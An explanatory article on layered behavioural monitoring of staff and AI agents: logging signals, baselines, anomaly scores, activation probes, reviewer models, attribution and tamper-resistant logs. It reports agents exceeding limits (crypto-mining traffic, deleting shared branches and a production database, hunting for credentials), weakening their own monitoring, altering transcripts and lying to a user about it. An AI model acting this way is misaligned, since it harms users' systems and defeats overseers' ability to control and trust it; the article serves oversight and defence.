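# Layered behavioural monitoring of staff and AI agents

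## What layered behavioural monitoring is

Layered behavioural monitoring is a method organisations use to watch the people and software that act on their computer systems. The organisation records easily collected facts about all activity, compares them with a model of normal behaviour, and closely examines only the small part that looks unusual. Security teams developed the method to monitor employees and intruders who use employees' accounts. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies extended it to agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands or send requests.

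The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, went through most of the stages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google logged employees' badge times, login addresses and file transfers, and automated tools and human analysts regularly checked the access records for malicious activity. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded files from Google's network to a personal account. Google detected the upload, and on 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files.

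On 26 December he resigned. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of a Chinese start-up. The company remotely locked his laptop and searched older records of his network activity. Investigators found that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. Camera footage from the building entrance showed that badge records placing him at the office were false. A Google spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* said the company then quickly referred the case to law enforcement.

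A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026. In August the judge upheld the seven convictions for theft of trade secrets but threw out the seven for economic espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding meant or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

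The case is mixed evidence for the value of monitoring. The uploads went on for about a year before Google acted on any of them, and the first interview produced a false assurance. Google's routine logs on everybody eventually helped, because they let its investigators reconstruct that year once they had a reason to look.

### Terms and an example firm

A *signal* is a quantity that an organisation routinely records about behaviour, such as files opened per day or commands refused. Signals accumulate over a *session*, one continuous run of work by a person or an agent. The organisation compares new behaviour with a *baseline*, which is a model of normal behaviour. An *anomaly* is behaviour that departs from the baseline by more than a set amount, whether or not it does harm. For example, an engineer who moves a huge volume of data during an approved migration has produced an anomaly but done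 nothing wrong. *Drift* is a lasting change in behaviour, sudden or gradual, that can have causes as different as a promotion and theft.

Review happens in *tiers*. Each tier handles fewer cases than the one before and puts more effort into each. *Escalation* means passing a case from one tier to the next. In Ding's case, the detected upload led to an interview, and the news from Beijing led to a full search of his history. For agents, AI often does the review in two of the tiers. One uses an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical state while the model runs. The other uses a *reviewer model*, a separate AI model that reads the record of a session and judges it.

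The remaining terms are proportions, illustrated here with an invented firm. The firm has 2,000 staff, and its agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. An automated first tier checks every action and flags 508, of which 8 are harmful and 500 harmless.

| Term | Meaning | At the example firm |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are in fact harmful | 10 of 100,000, or 0.01% |
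| Recall | Share of harmful cases that the tier flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Miss rate | One minus recall | 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the tier flags | 500 of 99,990, or about 0.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful | 8 of 508, or about 1.6% |
| Coverage | Share of all activity that a tier examines | 100% for the first tier, about 0.5% for the second |

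The false positive rate and the precision describe the same 500 mistakes but give very different impressions. The tier wrongly flags only one in 200 harmless actions, yet only about one in 64 flagged actions is harmful.

### Why not examine everything, or simply write rules

Reviewing every action closely is expensive. If a person at the example firm spent one minute on each agent action, a day's actions would take 1,667 hours to review, which is a full working day for about 208 people, a tenth of the staff. Reviewer models cost less, but a thorough one still costs money on every action, and it delays the action if the action has to wait for the verdict. For staff, close reading of everyone's files and messages also invades the privacy of many people who have done nothing wrong, and in many countries the law restricts it.

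A less obvious limit is reviewers' attention. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

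Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that it sells as part of the product, and the testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk in the test environment. But the test environment does not easily explain the fall over the course of a session, because it did not change during the session. Users also reject 39% of plans when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval. People seem to judge reasonably well when the questions are few and worth asking, and a tiered system is meant to send them only such questions.

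Fixed rules are enough for some events, and organisations do use them. A security team lists forbidden events in advance, such as any attempt to open a file outside one's permissions, and raises an alarm whenever one occurs. But insiders mostly do harm with access they legitimately have. Ding's job entitled him to see confidential material about Google's data centres, so a rule about permissions would not have raised an alarm when he opened it.

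Whether an event is suspicious often depends on who is acting and what that person usually does. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?*, an introduction to monitoring software for staff, gives the example of a marketing employee who starts pulling customers' credit card records, which would be routine for someone in billing. With agents, it often depends on what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log, in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. A rule against deletion would have stopped this, but it would also have blocked the deletions that users wanted.

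Baselines can also fail. They raise alarms over rare but approved work, such as the data migration above, and they can learn to accept misconduct that recurs without correction. IBM describes a vendor that simulated the same data breach in repeated sales demonstrations, so its tool might come to treat the breach as normal and stop raising alerts. Many products therefore combine written rules with learned baselines. Many also add up small anomalies into a risk score for each user and alert the security team only when the score passes a threshold.

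### From intrusion detection to AI agents

The basic design goes back to a model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. A system based on it keeps a profile of each user's past activity, matches each new entry in the computer's audit log to the right profile, updates the profile and reports anomalies. The model did not depend on a particular machine or a list of known attacks, and many later intrusion-detection systems followed it.

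Insider-threat programmes added an organisation around the software that Denning's model covered. In October 2011, after the leak of US diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, President Obama's Executive Order 13587 required federal agencies with classified computer networks to set up programmes for detecting and preventing insider threats. Companies run similar programmes, which typically combine computer logs with personnel information, such as whether an employee has given notice.

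Commercial tools for this work became known as user behaviour analytics. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, the research firm Gartner coined the broader term "user and entity behavior analytics" in 2015 for tools that also build baselines for servers, routers and other devices. Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst, has called the two terms roughly synonymous. Still, once security teams were building baselines for devices as well as people, AI agents were a natural addition.

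A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba was unprepared for that case. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of an agent model called ROME, reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers early one morning. The traffic included patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first took it for an ordinary security problem, perhaps a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring across separate training runs. When staff matched the firewall's timestamps with the agent's logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, though no one had instructed it to produce such traffic.

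The first signal there came from a general-purpose firewall, and people had to work out by hand that an agent was responsible. Within a year, some AI companies had purpose-built monitoring systems. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, which starts with activation probes, moves on to a reviewer model and automated investigation, and ends with a human response.

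### How agents differ from staff

The plainest difference between AI agents and staff is speed. In a long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check caught the commands before they ran. A human administrator could make the same mistake, but would work more slowly, so a colleague would have a better chance of noticing during the preparations.

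Agents also exist in many copies. The example firm's 2,000 employees each have their own habits, but its agents may all run on one or two models, so a fault in a model can appear wherever the firm uses it. Sharing a model also makes it easier to build a baseline, because thousands of sessions with the same model supply a history that no new employee has. However, the copies do not behave identically. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks, partly by giving agents the same task several times and measuring how much the outcomes and sequences of actions differed. It found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. If an agent's actions vary each time it does harmless work, an unusual sequence of actions is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

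Employees change jobs and habits one at a time, and mostly slowly, but when a firm replaces the model behind its agents, every copy may behave differently from that day on. A baseline built on the old version may then no longer fit.

Agents are in one respect much easier to monitor than employees. A firm can record every command an agent issues, every reply it receives and the instructions it was given. It can also rerun the agent on the same task, which it cannot do with an employee. A good deal of what employees do leaves no trace on the company's systems. For example, the discovery of a presentation in Beijing changed the Ding investigation. Firms can also use activation probes to monitor an agent's internal activations, and these probes have no counterpart for people.

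Even a full record does not always show who acted. Agents often use a person's credentials (the passwords or digital keys that identify a user to a system), so a log may record an agent's actions as the employee's. Agents can also find credentials nobody meant them to use. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other keys. Unless the firm labels agent sessions separately, the agent's behaviour becomes part of the employee's baseline and distorts it.

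Staff and agents also cause harm for different reasons. An investigator will ask about a staff member's money, grievances or new employer. For agents, Anthropic lists four causes: excessive eagerness to finish the task, honest mistakes, hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads, and a goal of the model's own. It tuned its check mainly to the first two. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. No warning sign like a resignation letter precedes such an incident, so the monitor can rely only on the agent's behaviour.

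### Blocking beforehand and reviewing afterwards

Monitoring can use a *blocking check*, which examines an action before it takes effect and can stop it, or a *later review*, which examines the record after the action or the whole session is over. Google has used both on its staff. It automatically limited the network access of employees travelling to certain countries, which is a blocking check. Its search of Ding's old uploads was a later review and could not recover the files.

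A blocking check holds up the work while it runs, so it has to be quick and rely on what is known at that moment. Anthropic's engineers found that the company's check for Claude Code wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A reviewer with more time could ask the user, but by then the agent might have deleted the branch or database.

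False alarms at this point disrupt agents less than people. After a refusal, Claude Code usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks its user for permission. It returns to manual approval only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. An employee loses time and patience when the system keeps refusing legitimate work.

Later review suits harm that builds up over many actions, none of which would justify a block by itself. It can also run at large scale. OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions this way over five months, and about 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own tests, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. Faster review could eventually let OpenAI check actions before they happen. Until then the delay matters, because the example firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day and complete more than 4,000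 in an average hour before a review that comes an hour late.

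## What is recorded about staff and agents

Organisations keep two kinds of record about behaviour. An *activity record* shows that something happened. For an email, it lists the sender, recipient, time and size. A *content record* holds the email itself. Computers already write many activity records for billing and repairs, and each takes up little space, so monitoring teams can collect them on everyone. Content records are bulkier and more intrusive, but a reviewer usually needs them to judge whether an anomaly did harm.

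### Signals about staff

The usual signals about staff are all activity records.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | Use of an account at an odd hour, or from a new device or country | Whether the account's owner was the person using it |
| File access | Interest in material outside someone's normal work | Why the person opened it, or what they did with it afterwards |
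| Data volumes | Bulk copying or an unusually large upload | What the data contained |
| Privilege changes | An account gaining powers that its user's job does not require | Misuse of access that the person already had |
| Badge records | A card in use at a strange time or place | Whether the cardholder was carrying the card |

Login services, network equipment and door readers produce these records in normal operation. Much of the expense comes from matching them up. A door reader stores a card number, a file server stores an account name, and a router stores a machine's address, so somebody has to maintain the list that links all three to one employee as people change laptops and jobs.

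File access tends to produce the most records, because an ordinary program can open hundreds of files that its user never chose. If each of the example firm's 2,000 employees generated 5,000 access records a day, at 500 bytes each, the firm would add 5 gigabytes a day. That is cheap to store, but many of the ten million entries would show files that programs opened automatically rather than files that employees chose to open. Privilege changes are much rarer. A firm of this size might record a few dozen a day, few enough for its security team to compare each one with the request that justified it.

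Some misconduct shows up only when a team compares signals. For example, a badge reader may place an employee in the office while their account logs in from another continent. Each record looks normal by itself, and even together they do not show a motive.

### Signals about agents

An agent acts on a company's systems through its tools, so a list of its tool calls covers most of what it did. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software's operating records, has drafted conventions for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model the application requested and the model that responded. Other fields record the number of tokens (word fragments) in the model's input and output, and the type of any error. For each tool call, the project's *Semantic conventions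 for generative client AI spans* adds the tool's name and type and an identifier for the call.

Some tool names are more informative than others. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a tool called "Flights", whose purpose is fairly clear. A coding agent, however, may do most of its work through one general tool that runs commands, and that tool's name doesn't show whether a command ran a harmless test or deleted something. Automatic recording can also miss tools that an application runs with its own code, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those records by hand.

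*Refused actions* take almost no extra work to collect, because the check already produces the decision. A run of refusals in one session can reveal an agent repeatedly trying to exceed its limits, but the count also depends on how strict the check is. If the example firm's check wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code, it would refuse about 400 of them a day. Harm that an agent does within its permissions produces no refusals. OpenTelemetry's tool-call record has no separate field for refusals, so a firm has to define one or record refusals together with timeouts and other errors.

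*Error rates* are just as easy to record, and most errors have mundane causes. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems fail, lists wrongly formatted requests, mismatched interfaces and ordinary system failures among them. A low error rate is weak evidence of good behaviour because, as the survey also points out, an agent can finish without any error and still fail at the task, for instance by building a program that runs but is full of bugs.

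*Token use* is already recorded for billing, since model providers generally charge by the token. A sudden rise can mean that an agent is stuck in a loop, that a group of agents are flooding one another with messages, or that somebody set a harder task.

*Network destinations* have to come from firewalls and similar equipment, because OpenTelemetry's server-address field identifies the server that runs the model, not the sites a tool contacts. Contact with an unfamiliar site is a useful warning, as it was for the Alibaba team. But a firewall may identify the sender only by its machine. If several agents share that machine, staff must work out which one was responsible, unless the firm gives each agent its own network identity.

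Commercial products already collect many of these signals together. The security company Exabeam tracks request volumes, token use, tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity for both users and their agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026). The monitoring company Honeycomb documents that Claude Code sets several of the OpenTelemetry fields itself, including the conversation, model and tool name. The OpenTelemetry conventions are still in development, and their new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*. A firm that adopts them now should record which version it uses, because a renamed field may otherwise look like a change in behaviour later.

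### Storing content and reasoning

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the instructions an agent received, the messages it exchanged with the model, and the arguments and results of its tool calls. OpenTelemetry gives size, storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons for leaving out instructions and messages.

The field for input messages takes up a lot of space because an application typically sends the model the whole conversation again at each step, and the field holds all of it. If a session has 100 steps and each adds 2 kilobytes of text, storing each new piece once would take 200 kilobytes. Storing the full input at each step would take 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) kilobytes, or about 10 megabytes, which is 50 times as much. At the example firm, 1,000 such sessions would account for the day's 100,000 actions, and they would take 200 megabytes a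 day with the first method and 10 gigabytes with the second.

For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the activity record. This suits tiered review, because the first tier can run on activity records alone and a reviewer opens the content only when a case escalates. The default setting, which omits the content, is a poor fit for agents that mainly run commands, because a reviewer would learn that a command ran but not which one. The omission also matters after an alarm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers whose agents its monitoring has stopped, tells them to preserve request and response identifiers and tool calls, and to have someone compare the agent's actions with the intended work. A customer that never stored the arguments could make only part of that comparison.

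*Reasoning text* has no equivalent for staff. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and those steps can reveal whether an agent that deleted a file misread the request or decided to go beyond it. Storing this text costs the same as storing other text, although some providers give customers only a summary. The text is also an incomplete account of what the model computed. It sometimes leaves out information the model used, and some of it is hard for people to follow. A worrying passage is a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning does not show that the agent acted properly.

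### How an activation probe works

An activation probe bypasses the written text and reads the model's internal numbers. A language model processes text token by token, and at each token every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A simple probe takes the list from one layer and turns it into a score:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are weights that set how much each activation counts, and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe read only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = −3. Activations of 4 and 1 would give 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and a score of 0.98. Activations of 1 and 2 would give 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, and a score of 0.05.

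To find the weights, engineers collect examples that people have labelled, for instance by whether they contain an attempt to get around a restriction. They run the model on these examples, save the activations, and use a standard fitting procedure to choose the weights that best separate the two groups. While the agent works, the monitor computes a score at each token. It escalates the session if a summary of the scores over a stretch of text, such as the average or the maximum, passes a threshold.

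Running a probe takes very little compute. A probe that reads 8,000 activations performs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly 100 billion, so it is practical to run probes on everything. Collecting good labelled examples takes more resources than running the probe. Engineers also need to test the probe again, and probably refit it, whenever the model changes, because the same position in the list of activations may then represent something else.

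A probe can react before the agent acts, because the activations exist before the model has finished writing a command. But a high score means only that the activations resemble those in the labelled examples. The score may reflect the subject matter, so an agent replacing old passwords at its user's request could score much like one stealing them. The score comes without an explanation, so another tier has to examine the case. Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so a firm that rents a closed model over the internet depends on the provider for probes, while a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can build its own.

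### Attributing an action

All these signals are much less useful if the firm cannot tell whose behaviour they describe, which can happen when an agent works under an employee's account. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this lets the agent impersonate the user and undermines accountability. The employee may be blamed for the agent's actions, or may blame the agent for her own. Long-lived access keys cause a similar problem, because anyone who obtains a key can use it and the log entry identifies only the key, not the user.

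NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, have drafted similar requirements. Their draft, *AI-Auth* (2026), requires every agent to have a unique, stable identifier that audit records can rely on. An IETF working group later adopted the draft, listed as Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and replaced it with a new version. The design puts the user and the agent in separate fields, according to the developer site TechStackups, so a log can show which agent acted and for whom.

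McGuinness's *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens* points out that without such fields, a system may be unable to distinguish a person acting directly from software acting for that person or for nobody in particular. OpenTelemetry's fields identify the agent and its version but not the person who authorised it. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* attributes this gap to a design meant for developers tracing faults rather than for auditors. A firm that wants to log the authorising person has to add that field itself.

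Attribution becomes harder when one agent hands work to another. An existing standard for delegated access has a field for the immediate actor. IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), another draft, would add a history of every handover, so that an investigator could trace work from one agent back to the agent that handed it over. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing methods assume a single organisation and only a few handovers. Identifiers can be messy even within one piece of software. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, developers of the website system found that every tool displaying an agent's trail had to decode informal labels and rebuild the links between parent and sub-agent for itself. No existing tool could read one newly added label.

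An invented case at the example firm shows why the extra fields are useful. Dana Ortiz, who works in billing, starts an agent called planner-02, and 3,100 customer records later disappear from the live database.

| Field | Unclear entry | Clear entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 | 14:02:11 |
| Action | Delete 3,100 records, live database | Delete 3,100 records, live database |
| Acting party | d.ortiz | Agent cleanup-07, version 4.2 |
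| Acting for | Missing | d.ortiz |
| Agent that handed over the work | Missing | planner-02, owned by the platform team |
| Permission from d.ortiz to planner-02 | Missing | Delete duplicates, test database only |
| Permission from planner-02 to cleanup-07 | Missing | Delete duplicates, all databases |
| Session and parent session | Missing | S-5521, started from S-5519 |
| Tool call | Missing | C-88310 |
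| Content | Missing | Reference to the stored instructions and arguments |

The unclear entry does not show whether Ortiz deleted the records herself, her agent deleted them on her instructions or against them, or somebody else did so using her password. An investigator would probably begin by questioning Ortiz. The clear entry shows that she allowed deletions only in the test database, that planner-02 passed on a wider permission than it had received, and that cleanup-07 stayed within the permission it was given. The platform team has to answer for the handover, and whoever runs the permission system has to explain why an agent could grant more authority than it held.

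The entry includes a responsible team because the firm assigned planner-02 an owner. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a similar recommendation that every agent have a human owner who approves what it may do and which systems it may access. The entry does not show why planner-02 widened the permission, so the investigator would follow the reference to the stored content to find out. The field for the acting party is reliable only if cleanup-07 has its own credential. If it could log in with Ortiz's password, the system would record her as the acting party, regardless of how many fields the log had.

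### Keeping records out of reach

A record is poor evidence if the person or agent it describes can change it. Among staff, system administrators are the difficult case because they may control the machines that hold the logs. Agents pose a similar risk when they have permission to edit files or settings on the machine that records their actions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which agents weakened its monitoring during internal coding tasks, but it did not rate them among its most severe.

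An agent's own account cannot fill the gap in the records. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in one of the October cases, the agent falsely denied to its user what it had done.

The usual remedy is to keep logs out of the control of those whose work they record. The software that carries out an agent's tool call writes the log entry, so the agent does not report on itself. The software immediately sends the entry to another system, which accepts new entries but does not let the agent or its user edit or delete old ones. A different team holds the administrator rights to that system. The same arrangement works for staff logs, and it also protects honest administrators from suspicion.

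Firms can also link the entries so that they can detect later changes. The logging system computes a short digital fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any that follows. The firm has to store the most recent fingerprint somewhere else, or an intruder with full control could recompute the whole chain. Numbering the entries at their source helps expose missing ones, and an alarm can sound if a machine that normally reports every minute stops reporting.

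Standards bodies have not settled how to record agents' actions. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation, but do not propose a method. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that each system involved produce audit records and pass along shared information that links the records.

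Having several recorders also helps catch entries that were false from the start, which secure storage cannot do. Ding's badge records were such entries, and the entrance camera could expose them because it separately recorded who came in.

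## How a baseline of normal behaviour is built

When a log shows that an employee downloaded 120 files on Tuesday, the security team needs a baseline of how many to expect before it can judge whether that is unusual. To build one, the team has to choose whose behaviour to compare the employee's with and how to turn the difference into a score.

### Three reference points

The team can compare a person's or agent's behaviour with their past behaviour, with that of a peer group that does similar work, or with the task or role the firm authorised. Software can learn the first two from records, but somebody has to write down the third. In each of these invented cases at the example firm, only one comparison raises an alarm.

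| Case | Own past | Peer group | Authorised role |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer who usually downloads about 20 files a day downloads 120, as her teammates often do | Unusual | Normal | Allowed |
| An account manager has exported 300 client records a week since he joined, while his colleagues export about 20 | Normal | Unusual | Allowed |
| Because of a setup mistake, every invoice agent has read salary files since its first day | Normal | Normal | Outside the role |

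The first two anomalies may be harmless, since the engineer may have a new project and the account manager may have the biggest clients. The invoice agents are making a mistake whatever the explanation, but more data on them would not reveal it, because the same mistake appears in all of the data.

Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, tried several comparisons on real staff records. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded their project, PRODIGAL. Ranking each day among the same person's other days worked best, but the test favoured that comparison. Specialists had added short bursts of simulated misconduct to the records of ordinary employees, so the misconduct always broke with the person's habits, and nobody in the test resembled the account manager, whose behaviour never changed.

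For agents, a written role can be detailed. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Intent Profile" that Microsoft researchers extract from company policy, the agent's role and its developer's configuration. It lists the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. If the sources conflict, company policy overrides the role, and the role overrides the configuration. The profile lets a monitor treat the same action differently for different agents. For example, analysing a hostile instruction is ordinary work for a security agent but not for one that plans travel.

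The team tested the profile on more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test suite in which attackers plant instructions in material that agents read. It measured detection by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUC was 0.843 without any context, 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration and 0.949 with the profile. These runs mostly tested detection of hijacked agents. The team tested detection of requests that were merely outside an agent's job on 887 examples it generated itself, and the profile raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, from 8% to 76%.

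A firm can also compare an agent's record with what its supplier promised. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose documentation specifies responses in under 200 milliseconds but whose 30-day record shows 220. That mismatch would raise a flag, although an overloaded server could explain it as easily as tampering.

### Turning a difference into a score

The *standard score* measures how far a value lies from the average, in units of the usual spread:

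z = (x − m) / s

Here x is today's value, m is the mean of past values and s is their standard deviation. A common rule is to flag scores above 3. The weakness is that one extreme day in the past changes both m and s. The *robust score* avoids this by using the median, which is the middle value, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that middle value:

robust z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

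The constant puts the two scores on the same scale when the data follow a bell curve.

Suppose the engineer's downloads on eleven past days, in order of size, were 12, 14, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 26, 30 and 400. The 400 came from an approved data migration. Today she downloads 120.

| | Standard score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Mean: 55 | Median: 21 |
| Spread | Standard deviation: 114.5 | MAD: 4 |
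| Score for 120 downloads | (120 − 55) / 114.5 = 0.6 | 0.6745 × (120 − 21) / 4 = 16.7 |
| Lowest count that scores above 3 | 399 | 39 |

The migration pulled the mean above every ordinary day's count and made the standard deviation about 20 times as large as it would be without it. The standard score therefore does not flag 120 downloads, but the robust score clearly does. A ranking of the kind that worked best in PRODIGAL would put today second out of twelve, but it would not show how far 120 is above 30.

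The robust score may raise more alarms than the team wants, since it would flag a moderately busy day of 39 downloads. It also fails on signals that are usually zero. If an agent has no refused actions on most days, the median and the MAD are both zero and the formula divides by zero, so the team has to set a minimum spread.

Some days are strange only in combination. The *Mahalanobis distance* scores several signals together:

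D = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

Now x is the list of today's values and m the list of their means. S is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each signal varies and how strongly each pair moves together. For two signals with standard scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation r, the formula becomes:

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the number of files opened and the amount of data read have a correlation of 0.9. On a busy day when both score 2, D is about 2.1. On a day when the number of files scores −2 and the amount of data scores 2, D is about 8.9. Neither signal alone would pass a threshold of 3, but reading far more data than usual from far fewer files is odd and might mean that someone copied a whole database.

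The method needs a lot of past data. With 100 signals, S contains 5,050 separate quantities, and one person's working days over a year are too few to estimate them well. Past outliers also distort S, much as they distort the standard deviation.

An *isolation forest* scores each day by how easily it can be separated from the others, rather than by comparing it with an average. The program picks a signal at random and splits the days into two groups at a random point in that signal's range. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every day is alone. A day with unusual values tends to end up alone after a few splits, while a typical day needs many because so many others resemble it. The program repeats this with hundreds of random sequences of splits and gives the highest scores to the days that needed the fewest on average. The method works with signals that do not follow a bell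 curve, but an analyst still has to work out which signals caused a score.

### When the history misleads

New employees have no past to compare with. A team can start from the peer group and give more weight to the person's own record as it grows:

expected value = (n × own mean + k × peer mean) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of days on record, and k is the number of days the peer average counts for. With k = 20, a newcomer who averages 40 downloads a day among peers who average 20 has an expected value of 24 after five days and 35 after sixty. The expected value gradually moves towards the newcomer's own average, so someone who starts stealing in the first week will come to look normal. A separate comparison with peers guards against that. The firm can build a history for a new agent before deployment by running it on test tasks, although real work may differ from the tests.

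Seasonal work causes another kind of false alarm. Accountants may handle far more files at the end of each quarter, and a year of records contains only four such periods. Comparing each person with everyone else on the same day helps because, as Senator and colleagues point out, it dampens swings that affect the whole firm. But it also hides misconduct or faults that affect everybody at once. If an update makes all the firm's agents read too many files, each will look normal beside the others that day.

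Misconduct may already be present when the records begin. PRODIGAL's researchers treated all of the real employees' activity as innocent, reasoning that malicious insiders are rare. That is reasonable for the average employee, but a thief's baseline will include the thefts. Ding uploaded files for a year, so a baseline that began in May 2022 would have included uploads from the start. The robust score tolerates some of this, but once misconduct occurs on more than half of the days in the record, the median reflects misconduct. Comparison with peers can reveal that one individual's history is contaminated, and comparison with a written role can reveal the same about a whole group.

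A baseline is hard to build for many agents because no two of their tasks are alike. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit agent that handles a simple bank reconciliation in one session and a complex comparison of many documents in the next. If its average accuracy is 87%, it could be right 87% of the time on every kind of task, or 95% of the time on ninety easy tasks and 15% of the time on ten hard ones.

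Separate baselines for each kind of work reduce this problem. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large technology company, and his detectors missed bulk copying that appeared in only one log. After he added a baseline for each combination of account, database table and hour, the detectors caught 29 of 39 such cases. But finer divisions leave fewer records in each baseline, which brings back the problem of newcomers with no history.

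### Variation between an agent's runs

Boston and colleagues propose treating the variation itself as a signal. An agent with a good average and steady results is predictable, while one with the same average and erratic results may be failing badly on some tasks. They compare each run with all the others:

zᵣ = (xᵣ − m₋ᵣ) / s₋ᵣ

xᵣ is the run's result, and m₋ᵣ and s₋ᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of every run except that one. Leaving the run out stops it from inflating the spread against which the formula judges it. This does not protect against other outliers. The calculation for the engineer above already left today out, and the old migration day still hid it.

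They tested the idea on an early-stage agent system for auditing, using invented company documents. For 100 companies they ran the system once on clean documents and once on a version with a planted error, and for 20 more they ran it only on clean documents, for a total of 220 runs. They expected variation to separate the runs with errors from the clean ones, but it did not. The system applied an invoice template to every type of document and never passed related documents to the step that should have compared them. These faults produced the same warnings whether or not the documents contained an error.

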